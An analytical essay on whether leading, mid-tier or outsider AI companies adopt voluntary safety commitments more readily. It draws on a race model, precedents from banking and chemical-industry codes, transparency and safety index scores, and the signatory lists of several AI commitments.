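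Even the strongest team in this example is far from safe, and more competition would make it less safe. A team with a capability of 1.8 would take full precautions if there were two teams instead of five, but its safety level would fall to 0.33 if there were ten. Safety would still rise with rank, but the differences between teams would be smaller.

Teams' safety choices also depend on what they know about capabilities. If teams don't know even their own capabilities, they all choose the same safety level and rank makes no difference. If everyone's capability is public, the winner's safety level depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. The winner chooses s = Δ/e, again up to a maximum of 1.

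Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.3, so it chooses a safety level of 0.6. To overtake it, the second team would have to reduce its own safety to just under 0.3, for an expected payoff of about 0.3. If it lets the leader win, it gets half of 0.6, which is also 0.3, so it gains nothing by reducing its safety. But if the leader raised its safety to 0.7, the second team could win with a safety level of almost 0.4 and would prefer that to the 0.35 it gets from losing.

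The public version is probably closer to the AI industry, since companies can learn a lot about one another from released models and benchmark scores. It is also less encouraging about leaders, because a company with a lead of 0.05 would choose a safety level of only 0.1, however capable it was. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been competing closely, so the model gives little reason to expect much caution from whichever of them is briefly ahead.

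### What the race model leaves out

The race model covers safety effort, not public promises. It doesn't include signing or publishing anything, and it has no customers, campaigners or regulators to impress. At most, it is relevant to whether companies follow through on their commitments, for example in how long they test an AI model before release.

The model's logic could even imply that weaker labs sign commitments more readily than leaders. A weaker lab takes fewer precautions than a leader, but it can easily promise to take many, especially if the promise covers only frontier models.

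Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the race happens once, that every team feels the same enmity towards every other, and that a disaster is equally bad for all of them. Later models change some of these assumptions:

- *To regulate or not* (2019) describes a race over many rounds. Developers that ignore safety avoid its costs and move faster, but they alone bear the risk. Differences in speed come from skipping precautions rather than from talent, so a developer in the lead is likely to be one that cut corners. In such a race, low safety produces high rank, the reverse of what Armstrong and colleagues found.
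- *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers a race in which the winner gains a large advantage and a catastrophe would hit everyone. The players deploy early however large the catastrophe might be, as if the risk did not exist. If this is right, a company won't become more careful just because it has more to lose from a shared disaster.
- *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the original race to study a promise by AI companies to give away part of any enormous future profits. Such a promise would presumably reduce enmity, because losing matters less if the winner shares. In the example with five teams, halving enmity to 0.25 would raise the strongest team's safety from 0.60 to 0.90, and the weakest team's from 0.07 to 0.10.

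Of these changes, only the windfall clause lets a public promise affect the race, and only if the other teams believe the promise.

### Which banks adopted the Equator Principles

Theory alone doesn't settle whether leaders conform most, but voluntary codes with a longer record can help. One such code covers bank lending to large projects such as dams. Campaigners had been attacking banks for financing projects that damaged the environment and local communities, and no industry-wide law covered the problem. On 4 June 2003, eight banks, including Barclays, Citigroup and the Royal Bank of Scotland, announced that they would follow the code, called the Equator Principles. *The Equator Principles*, a paper for a United Nations inquiry, counts ten founding members and 83 members by December 2015.

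A bank that adopts the Principles sorts projects into three categories by the harm they could do. It assesses the social and environmental effects of projects in the two riskier categories and refuses to finance borrowers who won't or can't comply. Contreras and colleagues studied 761 banks that led project loans between 2003 and 2014. Only 60 of them (8%) had adopted the Principles by the end of that period.

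| Period | New adopters | Of these, from Western Europe, the US or Canada |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 14 | 12 |
| 2004–2006 | 14 | 8 |
| 2007–2009 | 19 | 12 |
| 2010–2012 | 8 | 5 |
| 2013–2014 | 5 | 3 |

Bigger banks adopted sooner. Among banks that campaigners had not recently targeted, each extra percentage point of the project-loan market raised the adoption rate by 42%. The average share in the data was about half a percent, so one percentage point is a large difference.

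Ability to pay probably does not explain why big banks were more likely to adopt. In a smaller sample with financial data, size predicted adoption but profitability did not. Contreras and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that complying cost a tiny fraction of the fees banks earned from a project. Writing a safety framework is similarly cheap for a large AI company, although running the tests it describes may not be.

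Scrutiny had less effect on banks with larger market shares, which the proverb about the big tree would not lead one to expect. BankTrack, which is supported by a network of campaign groups, publishes a list of loans that it calls "dodgy deals". For a bank with an average market share, appearing on the list raised the adoption rate by 67% in the following year. The estimates imply that this effect disappeared at a market share of about 1.6%. Among banks that BankTrack had targeted, each extra percentage point of market share lowered the adoption rate by about 11%.

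Contreras and colleagues suggest that the largest banks already had good reputations and would have lost more business by turning projects away. Phillips and Zuckerman made a similar argument about secure top law firms. This explanation also suggests that leading AI labs may adopt commitments early when nobody is forcing them, perhaps to shape the code, but resist when campaigners demand a change that would lose them customers.

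Banks were more likely to adopt the Principles when partners they worked with heavily had already done so. After 12 years, the estimated adoption rate was 55% for banks under strong pressure from such partners and 40% for those under weak pressure. But the first adopters, 14 banks that joined in 2003, exerted no more of this pressure than later adopters did.

China may be an exception to the rule that big banks adopt first. When *A critical study of the role of Chinese banks in sustainable development* appeared, only five Chinese banks had adopted the Principles. None of the five was state-owned, although the state owns the country's largest banks.

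### The large banks that left a climate alliance

Companies that join a voluntary commitment early don't always stay. In 2021, a group of banks formed the Net-Zero Banking Alliance and promised to align their lending and investment with the goals of the Paris climate agreement. The alliance had 144 members in October 2024, according to Argus Media. The six largest US banks had all left within about two months of Donald Trump's re-election that November.

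Goldman Sachs was the first of the six to leave, on 6 December (*Exodus by US banks worries climate advocates*, The Star, 2025). Wells Fargo followed about two weeks later, then Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley around the New Year. JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank by assets, was the last to leave, on 7 January (*JPMorgan Quits Climate Finance Group, Following Citi, BofA*, Bloomberg, 2025). By then only three US banks remained, including the much smaller Amalgamated Bank (*JPMorgan becomes the last big U.S. bank to quit climate-banking group*, American Banker).

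The largest bank held out longest, which could support the view that leaders conform most, but it left only a month after Goldman Sachs, also a high-standing bank. The more obvious pattern is that the six biggest US banks left together while a few small ones stayed. Trellis' *Watch for these signs on whether banks remain serious about net zero* puts the six at about 62% of the US banking industry and only 8% of the global market. Four large Canadian banks also left in January.

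These departures show a weakness in the scrutiny argument. A famous company faces pressure from whoever has influence at the time, and that pressure can be against a commitment as easily as for it. The banks joined when governments and investors wanted climate promises, and they left shortly before a president who opposed such policies took office. Argus Media notes that JPMorgan gave no reason for leaving, so the timing suggests political pressure but doesn't prove it. Leading AI developers, which depend on governments for contracts and permission to build data centres, could face a similar reversal.

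### Which chemical companies joined Responsible Care

The chemical industry offers evidence on who joins a voluntary code and whether members behave better. After the Bhopal disaster, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade group, created Responsible Care in 1989. Members had to follow ten principles and six codes containing over 100 management practices. For example, the codes required companies to work on reducing pollution but let them choose their own targets. Companies assessed their own progress without any required outside check, and by the time of King and Lenox's study the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply. AI safety frameworks are similar in that companies usually write their own thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have crossed them.

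King and Lenox combined membership records with the US government's register of toxic emissions, covering about 1,500 companies and 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. They measured how well known each company was by asking business students whether they recognised its name or brands.

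Large, well-known and specialised companies were all more likely to be members in 1990. The estimates imply that an otherwise average company with about 140 employees had a 3% chance of being a member, compared with 9% for one with about 1,100 employees. If every student recognised its name, the smaller company's chance would rise to about 25%. Companies that polluted more than similar firms were also more likely to be members, as were those in dirtier parts of the industry.

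These figures support the scrutiny and shared-reputation arguments, but many companies had joined the association before it made Responsible Care compulsory. They may have joined for its lobbying and then accepted the new programme. Companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 knew the programme was compulsory, so they are a better test. Size predicted joining about as strongly in this group as in 1990. Name recognition had a much smaller estimated effect, which could easily have been due to chance.

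Even the result for size supports the leader hypothesis less than it seems to. King and Lenox tested whether adoption rises steadily with size, and Contreras and colleagues tested whether it rises steadily with market share. Neither study tested whether adoption falls again near the top. Most of the chemical companies were small, so a rise in adoption from small to medium-sized firms could produce the result even if the largest firms conformed slightly less than medium-sized ones. These studies therefore provide little evidence about how leaders compare with mid-tier firms.

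King and Lenox found no evidence that members reduced their emissions faster than non-members. In their simpler comparison, members improved more slowly relative to similar firms. That difference was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for each company's fixed characteristics, but this test relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it had little chance of detecting an effect.

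Compared with the years before 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after the programme began, while members' rose by only about 2 points. This gap remained significant in the stricter test. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to companies outside it. They also suggest that membership may have worked as insurance, because a company could point to the programme after an accident and so felt less pressure to prevent one.

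The data have weaknesses. Members may have looked dirtier than they were because they reported their emissions more carefully, and they may have improved in ways the register didn't record, such as preparing better for emergencies. Still, the results are a reason for caution about leaders' signatures. If leading AI developers have the riskiest models, they have the most to gain from a code that makes them look careful, whether or not it changes what they do.

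King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with a voluntary body in the US nuclear industry, which Joseph Rees judged highly successful at reducing accident risk. The nuclear body had fewer members, who competed less with one another, and it could report a badly run plant to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. No comparable regulator backed the Seoul commitments when companies signed them.

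### High-status banks that broke the rules

Market share and size are only stand-ins for status. *Status and Corporate Illegality* (Krishnan and Kozhikode, 2015) measured status more directly and found that high-status banks followed the rules less. The study covered 82 commercial banks in India from 2005 to 2009 and examined complaints that banks or their agents had harassed borrowers who were behind on their payments. The harassment included threats, public humiliation and sometimes violence.

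Krishnan and Kozhikode measured banks' status using the preferred bankers named by India's 500 largest listed companies. A bank scored higher if it shared corporate clients with many other banks, especially well-connected ones. Each extra point of status went with 10% more harassment complaints. Status varied so widely that a bank one standard deviation higher would have more than four times as many. The result held when they controlled for a bank's size and for complaints about unrelated matters, so higher-status banks probably didn't draw more harassment complaints just because they had more customers or more demanding ones.

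This is close to a direct test of middle-status conformity among banks, but Krishnan and Kozhikode fitted a steady rise in rule-breaking with status and did not report a test for a curve. Their results therefore can't show whether banks at the very bottom also broke the rules more than those in the middle. The norm was also a legal one rather than a voluntary promise, and breaking it had identifiable victims.

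Krishnan and Kozhikode think that the Indian banks deviated because they were afraid of losing their position, whereas Phillips and Zuckerman's explanation for the law firm and analyst results was that top firms deviate because they feel secure. Corporate clients expected a prestigious bank to have few bad loans, and harassing borrowers was a way to recover the money. The link between status and harassment was stronger when a bank's bad loans had grown, and weaker when its corporate clients had good records on social responsibility.

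By the same reasoning, a leading AI developer would be most tempted to cut its safety testing when a rival's model was about to overtake its own. It would be less tempted if its biggest customers cared about how it had tested the model as well as how the model performed.

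## The case that other traits matter more than rank

If market rank determined how a company treats safety, Meta and xAI should behave much alike, since both are rich American companies whose models trail the best ones. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies' safety practices, gave Meta a D+ and xAI an F. Since the previous edition, Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh, although neither had changed market tier.

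Rank may therefore be only a proxy for other causes. Leading labs might look careful because their founders worry about AI, for example, and those founders might have been just as careful running a small company. A lab's customers, its home government, whether it releases its models openly, and its membership of an industry body could also matter. Comparing companies of similar rank that differ in one of these traits can help show whether that trait matters in its own right, but two AI companies seldom differ in only one way. For example, Meta and xAI have different founders, Meta has released far more of its models openly, and only Meta belongs to the main industry body.

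### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most detailed data for such comparisons come from an index that researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the third edition, published in December 2025 and still the latest a year later. Foundation models are large general-purpose models, like those behind ChatGPT. The index scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Each indicator records whether a company has made a particular fact about its flagship model public. Thirty-four indicators cover what goes into the model, such as training data, computing power and energy. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks and release, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company polices that use.

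Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to report on themselves. Seven did, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public sources, with some help from an AI agent. Two people separately scored each of the 1,300 answers and agreed on 89%. Companies could then dispute their scores or disclose more, which raised the average by about 10 points.

The final average was 41, down from 58 in 2024, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the researchers replaced or rewrote all but nine of the indicators and made some stricter. The table shows each company's score, and its fourth column counts only the ten indicators on risks and safeguards against them, such as whether the company tested for risks before release and published the results. The totals for DeepSeek and Alibaba come from the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025),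 because the paper's text omits them.

| Company | Tier | Score (of 100) | Risk and safeguard indicators met (of 10) | Customers | Flagship model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Outsider | 95 | 9 | Businesses | Open |
| Writer | Outsider | 72 | 4 | Businesses | Closed |
| AI21 Labs | Outsider | 66 | 6 | Businesses | Open |
| Anthropic | Leader | 46 | 7 | Both | Closed |
| Google | Leader | 41 | 3 | Both | Closed |
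| Amazon | Mid-tier | 39 | 5 | Businesses | Closed |
| OpenAI | Leader | 35 | 7 | Both | Closed |
| DeepSeek | Outsider | 32 | 2 | Both | Open |
| Meta | Mid-tier | 31 | 1 | Consumers | Open |
| Alibaba | Outsider | 26 | 0 | Both | Open |
| Mistral AI | Outsider | 18 | 1 | Both | Closed |
| Midjourney | Outsider | 14 | 0 | Consumers | Closed |
| xAI | Mid-tier | 14 | 0 | Both | Closed |

The leaders average 41, the mid-tier 28 and the outsiders 46, whereas middle-status conformity predicts that the mid-tier would score highest. But three companies that sell to businesses (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) raise the outsiders' average. The other four outsiders average about 23, so without those three the scores would rise with rank. The mid-tier average is also shaky because it covers only three companies, after Microsoft and Nvidia declined to take part.

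Each grouping of the 13 companies accounts for a share of the variation in their scores, measured as the sum of squared distances from the average. Random groups also account for some of it, so the last column gives the average share for random groups of the same sizes.

| Grouping | Average scores | Share of variation | Share for random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier | Leaders 41, mid-tier 28, outsiders 46 | 10% | 17% |
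| Customers | Businesses 68, both 30, consumers 23 | 63% | 17% |
| Release | Open 50, closed 35 | 10% | 8% |
| Home country | United States 43, elsewhere 36 | 2% | 8% |

Grouping the companies by tier explains their transparency less well than a random grouping would on average, while grouping them by customers explains it much better. With so few companies, IBM alone can change these figures a lot, but they offer little evidence that rank drives transparency.

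Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), written by members of the index team, attributes the scores mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, rather than to industry-wide incentives. The wide spread in scores supports this, since one company met every indicator on data and computing while two met none. But attributing the scores to choice leaves the variation mostly unexplained. IBM presumably had reasons for its choice, and its customers are an obvious place to look for them.

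### Transparency and safety

Transparency overlaps with safety commitments because many of those commitments are promises to publish something, and because outsiders can't check the rest unless companies disclose what they do. But a company can also earn transparency points for disclosing things that have little to do with severe risks, such as its water use, its organisation chart or the working conditions of its data labellers. Wan and colleagues also gave credit for describing safeguards, whether or not the safeguards were good. As with the scores for the White House commitments, a careful company that disclosed little would score badly.

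Some companies also have more to lose from disclosure than others. IBM met all 34 indicators on what goes into a model, while OpenAI and Anthropic met at most three each. Wan and colleagues point out that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from revealing their training data, and that companies may want to hide their computing power from competitors. IBM told them that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million to build, far less than a frontier model, so a rival would learn little of value about frontier models from IBM's disclosures.

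On the ten indicators closest to safety, the leaders met 5.7 on average, the outsiders 3.1 and the mid-tier 2. The leaders compare better with the mid-tier when the measure is closer to safety, although IBM still scores higher than all three leaders. Grouping companies by tier accounts for 19% of the variation on these indicators, barely more than random grouping would, while grouping them by customers accounts for 40%.

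### What business customers want to know

A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of that model's risks. It may want to know whether the training data were legal to use, how the developer tested the model and what protection it offers against attacks. Someone using a chatbot to plan a holiday probably won't ask about these things. IBM advertises its models to companies as offering "enterprise-grade trust". Public bodies have similar concerns. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, checks each model's documentation against the EU Code of Practice, on the grounds that poor documentation leaves the buyer to assess the risks.

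The 63% figure probably exaggerates the effect of customers. All four business suppliers wrote their own reports, which let them reveal facts that the researchers couldn't have found. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the rest averaged 25. But self-reporting can't be the whole explanation, because the business suppliers averaged 68, while the other three companies that wrote their own reports (Google, Meta and OpenAI) averaged 36.

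Companies that did not take part could also have biased the result. One told Wan and colleagues that this sort of transparency was not appropriate for companies focused on business customers. If they had scored it anyway, the average for business suppliers might well have been lower. They also sorted companies crudely, counting a developer as selling to both consumers and businesses if it had a phone app and a paid interface for programmers.

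Amazon and Meta are comparable because both are huge American companies in the mid-tier, and both wrote their own reports. If the type of customer matters among companies of the same rank, Amazon should do better, since it sells its models to businesses and Meta's main users are consumers. Amazon scored 39 to Meta's 31, and met five of the ten risk and safeguard indicators to Meta's one. Meta did worse even though its flagship model was open, which tends to raise scores. A company that switched from consumers to business customers without changing rank would be a better test. Its disclosures should improve after the switch, and Amazon's should get worse if it switched to consumers.

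### Open release

Developers of open models scored 15 points higher on average than developers of closed models, but they fell into two groups. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged about 81, while Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba averaged 30, less than the closed developers. On the ten risk and safeguard indicators, open and closed developers were almost level, at 3.6 and 3.4. Open developers seem to disclose more about how their models work, much of which anyone who downloads a model could find out anyway, but not more about the models' dangers.

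Mistral's scores are weak evidence that switching from an open model to a closed one lowers a lab's score. The researchers gave Mistral 55 in 2024, when they scored an open model, and 18 in 2025, when they scored Medium 3, a closed one. But by 2025 Mistral had also stopped writing its own report, and the indicators had changed. Meta's score fell by 29 points over the same period, although it wrote its own report both times and its flagship stayed open, so a drop of that size can happen without a change in release strategy.

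A cleaner test would compare open and closed models from the same company, which keeps rank, founders and home country the same. Alibaba, for example, releases the weights of many Qwen models but keeps those of its best one private. If release strategy matters, Alibaba would probably test its open and closed models differently before release. The difference could go in either direction. A developer can't recall weights once people have downloaded them, which is a reason to test open models more rigorously, but it may also feel less responsible for what others do with them.

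### Mistral's objection to safety indices

Mistral came last of nine companies in the 2026 AI Safety Index. In a statement quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, it argued that the index's method penalises open-source efforts like its own. Businesses that use an open model decide how to adapt and deploy it, so they can build in the controls their setting requires. Mistral added that it is also risky for a few companies to decide privately what is safe for everyone, and that open models under independent scrutiny are a check on that risk.

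Any index that rewards control over a model after release will favour closed developers. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block a user or withdraw the model, while a company that has given the weights away can do none of this. One of the Future of Life Institute's 37 indicators counts against open release, because users can retrain an open model to remove its safeguards. But part of the institute's privacy indicator favours open developers, whose customers can run a model without sending data to anyone.

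Most of Mistral's poor result had other causes. It had not published a safety framework. Open developers can write one as easily as closed developers can, and Meta had one when it released Llama 4 openly. Mistral's model also came last among the eight tested on all four of the index's safety benchmarks or benchmark collections. On one, which measures how often a model refuses requests it should refuse, Mistral scored 40%. Z.ai, which also releases the weights of its best model, had the highest score, 94%.

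Customers can add their own refusals well only if they know what they have been sold, and Mistral disclosed none of the 34 facts about what went into Medium 3. This weakens a defence Mistral could offer, that adding refusals is its customers' job. Medium 3 was closed, so its score on the transparency index can't be a penalty for openness. The claim about independent scrutiny also needs qualifying. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires, so outsiders can test these models freely but can't fully check how the developers made them.

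The objection matters for comparisons by rank because several outsiders are open developers. If an index undervalues what open developers do for safety, outsiders will look worse and adoption will appear to rise with rank. Comparing open developers only with one another avoids this problem, and Z.ai's result suggests that open developers differ a great deal.

### Home governments and industry bodies

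Alibaba is one of China's largest companies and DeepSeek is a start-up owned by a hedge fund, but they got the same result on 88 of the 100 transparency indicators. Given their total scores, they would have matched on about 59 by chance. Their shared home government might explain the similarity, but they also have the same mix of customers, and both released their flagship models openly.

Chinese labelling rules show more clearly what a government can do. A 2025 national standard requires companies to mark AI-generated text, images and sound, so the Future of Life Institute credited DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai with labelling text. Of the six non-Chinese companies it assessed, only Google had a working text watermark. It concluded that Z.ai's and Alibaba's grades largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own safety leadership. Governments can therefore override differences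 in rank, but here they did so by compulsion, so this is weak evidence about voluntary commitments. Official pressure can also affect whether Chinese companies sign such commitments.

American companies averaged 43 on the transparency index and the others averaged 36. Without IBM, the American average falls to about 37, so the gap nearly disappears. A company's home government also can't explain why Meta and xAI differ, since both are American. If governments matter more than rank, companies of every tier in one country should change course together while companies in the same tiers abroad do not. The American banks that left the climate alliance within weeks of one another fit that pattern, and AI companies might also change course together after an election.

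Membership of an industry body is harder to separate from rank. The main body, the Frontier Model Forum, consists of large and well-funded developers, and the five members that Wan and colleagues scored all landed in the middle of the table. The difference between Meta, which is a member, and xAI, which is not, is what one would expect if membership helped. But a company that already took safety more seriously would also be more likely to join. Showing that membership itself has an effect would require a company to improve after joining, and by more than a non-member of the same tier did over the same period. A similar test of American chemical companies in Responsible Care did not show such an effect.

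### Founders' beliefs

Founders control a young company more than managers control an old one, so their beliefs could easily matter more than its market position. But those beliefs are hard to find out, and public statements give the wrong prediction for xAI and Meta. Elon Musk has warned about the dangers of AI for more than a decade and helped found OpenAI partly for that reason, but his own company, xAI, tied for last place on transparency. Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, publicly dismissed fears of catastrophe, yet Meta did better than xAI.

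Mistral fits the explanation better, because its leaders play down extreme risks and its safety practices are weak. The Future of Life Institute found that what the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI say about safety differs from how their companies act in business and on legislation. Statements are therefore a poor measure of belief for both leading and mid-tier companies. The sacrifices founders made for safety before they faced outside scrutiny would be a better measure, but outsiders seldom learn about them.

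Anthropic and OpenAI are the most closely matched pair available. Both are American leaders with closed flagship models and both kinds of customer, and both belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a company with more emphasis on safety. If their beliefs matter, Anthropic should do more than OpenAI, and it did score higher, 46 to 35. It disclosed everything OpenAI did except the terms of its rewards for reporting flaws and its policy on deleting users' data. But each company met seven of the ten indicators on risks and safeguards, so the difference in their scores came from other kinds of disclosure.

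A change of leadership would provide more convincing evidence. If founders' beliefs matter more than rank, a company's practices should stay much the same as it rises or falls in the market, but change when the founders leave.

### Safety as a selling point for challengers

A challenger needs to give customers a reason to leave their current supplier. If it can't offer a much better or cheaper model, it can compete on safety. This works only if some customers or recruits care about safety, can see a difference and can't get the same thing from the market leader. This strategy gives a company below the top a reason to adopt a practice early, whereas middle-status conformity theory predicts that it will wait until the practice is normal.

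Anthropic, founded in 2021, is the obvious example. By its own account, it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became widely known, while Claude didn't go on general sale until March 2023. Anthropic couldn't match OpenAI's fame, but it could offer cautious businesses a supplier that publicly emphasized safety, and offer worried researchers a place to work. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the earliest of the safety frameworks, gave both groups a concrete policy to point to.

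Anthropic is now a leading company with a detailed safety framework. Being a leader may have made it more careful. Its reputation for safety may also have brought in the customers and staff that made it a leader, or its founders' beliefs may have attracted talented people who then produced both good models and strict policies. A survey of the industry in 2026 could not distinguish between these explanations, because all of them would leave the same pattern in the data.

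The timing of Anthropic's policy slightly supports this case. The policy came before the company's commercial success, so that success can't have caused it, though Anthropic's early place at the capability frontier could have. Other challengers also support the case, since Naver and Magic published frameworks early and IBM is the most transparent developer on record, yet none of the three has become a leader. Being careful isn't enough to raise a company's rank, and anyone who looks only at today's leaders will miss careful companies like these.

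Customers may also reward the appearance of safety. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute warned of "safety-washing", in which companies market their products as safer than the alternatives even though they differ only marginally on the largest risks. A company that treats safety purely as a selling point would likely focus on what buyers can see and lose interest once its rivals offer the same. A company whose founders are sincere would likely also pay for precautions that customers won't notice, such as tests on models it uses only internally, and keep paying for them after it has won the customers it wanted.

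## Who signed commitments and who published safety frameworks

Signing a commitment is one of the least demanding safety measures a company can take, and one of the easiest for customers to see. A company that treats safety purely as a selling point should sign as readily as a sincere one, so readers can't tell from a list of signatories which companies are sincere. The list can help show whether companies with different market positions sign at different rates.

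Wang and colleagues name the three groups of companies that signed the White House commitments. METR, a non-profit research group, lists the Seoul signatories in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified the four that joined late. Singer describes the Chinese round, and Mascellino describes the Accord. The EU signatories are those on the official list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) as of September 2026.

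| Round | Leaders | Mid-tier | Outsiders | Known refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | Inflection | None |
| White House, September 2023 | – | Nvidia | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | None |
| White House, July 2024 | – | – | Apple | None |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI | Cohere, G42, IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Naver, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute (TII), Z.ai | Outsiders: Chinese companies that the organisers approached, names unknown |
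| Seoul, added February 2025 | – | Nvidia | 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax | None |
| Chinese commitments, December 2024 | – | – | 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Z.ai | None |
| EU Code, from July 2025 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Amazon, Microsoft; xAI for the safety chapter only | AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, Linagora, Mistral, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow, Writer | Mid-tier: Meta; xAI for the other two chapters |
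| White House Accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Meta, Nvidia, xAI | – | Unclear for Amazon and Microsoft |

Only Chinese companies signed the Chinese commitments, so that round can't be used to compare tiers. The leaders signed all four other sets of commitments. The five mid-tier companies each signed three of the four. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign the Accord, Meta and Nvidia did not sign the EU Code, and xAI did not sign the White House commitments. xAI counts here as a signatory of the Code because it signed the safety chapter, though not the other two, on transparency and copyright.

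If three of these eight companies had complete records purely by luck, the chance that they would be the three leaders is 1 in 56, or about 2%. This would be good evidence against middle-status conformity, which predicts that mid-tier companies will sign at least as readily as leaders, if every company that didn't sign had chosen not to. But xAI was a few months old and had no model on the market when the first two groups signed the White House commitments, and it is unclear whether anyone approached it later. If xAI had no real chance to sign, and nobody asked Amazon or Microsoft to sign the Accord, then only Meta and Nvidia have turned anything down. The chance that two companies picked at random from the eight would both be mid-tier is 36%.

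### Who was invited

Large developers may sign commitments at a higher rate only because governments are more likely to invite them. Suppose a government invites all eight large developers and 10 of 100 small ones, and every invited company accepts. All the large developers will sign but only 10% of the small ones, even though rank had no effect on willingness to sign. Measuring willingness requires dividing the number of signatories by the number of companies invited, and governments rarely publish their invitation lists.

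*Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg among 31 guests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 31 people attended the White House lunch that produced the Accord. Only six companies signed it. Most of the other guests had little to refuse, because the Accord is for companies that train and deploy frontier models. These guests included the heads of the chipmakers Broadcom and Micron and of the software company ServiceNow, according to *白宫AI闭门会，史上最贵一桌饭，马斯克、黄仁勋左右护法* (汤, 2026). Apple, which had signed the 2023 commitments late, was not invited to the lunch.

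Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, also attended, and their companies do train large models. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that neither company signed. It is unclear whether they were asked to. If they were asked and declined, three in five of the mid-tier companies that were asked signed the Accord. If they weren't asked, every mid-tier company that was asked signed.

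Meta's signature has a different problem. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, apparently drafted the text, according to Stan. An unnamed source in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) said he began thinking about a pact at a White House state dinner the week before. A company will naturally sign a commitment it wrote, so Meta's signature is weak evidence that it was responding to what its audience expected.

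Fourteen months earlier, Meta had turned down the EU Code. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reports that Meta announced its refusal before the first list of signatories came out. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reports that 13 independent experts drew up the Code. Meta was in the mid-tier both times, so its rank can't explain why it refused one text and signed the other. Who wrote the text, and whether a regulator would use it to judge the company, may have mattered more.

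### The Chinese companies approached before Seoul

Seoul is the only government round in which some companies are known to have been approached but didn't sign. The organisers approached Chinese companies, and of these, only Z.ai signed. Singer doesn't name the others, but Future of Life Institute researchers confirm that neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek has ever signed.

Singer doubts that the companies stayed out because they lacked interest. China often launches a domestic version of an international initiative before joining the original. For example, it announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI summit, in 2023. Seven months after Seoul, 16 Chinese companies that had not signed there signed a similar Chinese text, some of it in identical language. They may have objected to the host rather than to the promises, although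 the Chinese text left out the strictest promise, on red lines.

Two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined the Seoul list on 7 February 2025, when the UK and Republic of Korea governments last added names. Like Z.ai, both are start-ups. None of China's biggest technology companies has signed, so within China the smaller developers were more willing to join an international scheme. Similarly, the Chinese banks that adopted the Equator Principles were smaller banks rather than the country's largest.

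The organisers also had reasons other than rank or caution to invite particular outsiders. The UK government announced the original 16 signatories as companies "spanning the globe" and highlighted those from China and the Middle East. A host that wants geographical spread will invite one or two companies from each region. This may explain why the United Arab Emirates, which has a small AI industry, supplied two signatories (G42 and TII), as many as Europe and Canada combined.

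### Schemes that any company can join

The EU Code avoids most of the invitation problem because any provider of a general-purpose model can sign it by emailing a form to the Commission. A missing name therefore usually means that the company decided against signing or never considered it. All three leaders signed in full, as did Amazon and Microsoft. Meta refused, Nvidia is not on the list of signatories, and xAI signed one of the three chapters.

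xAI's partial signature should count almost as much as a full one in a comparison of safety commitments, because the one chapter it signed covers severe risks. That chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Many of the 16 outsiders on the list, such as the Italian telecoms company Fastweb, therefore took on very little by signing it, unlike OpenAI.

The list of signatories has also changed. In August 2025, Euronews counted 26 companies among the first to sign. By September 2026, the official list had 21 full signatories and xAI, so at least four of the early signatories were no longer on it. All seven companies that Euronews named, including Amazon, Mistral and IBM, were still listed.

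Even in this round, a company's silence is hard to interpret. The Future of Life Institute records that Meta "declined to sign" the Code but that Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai have taken no public position. A company with few European customers might reasonably ignore the Code. Signing also makes it easier to show compliance with a law, so companies' decisions reflect legal strategy as well as willingness to make commitments.

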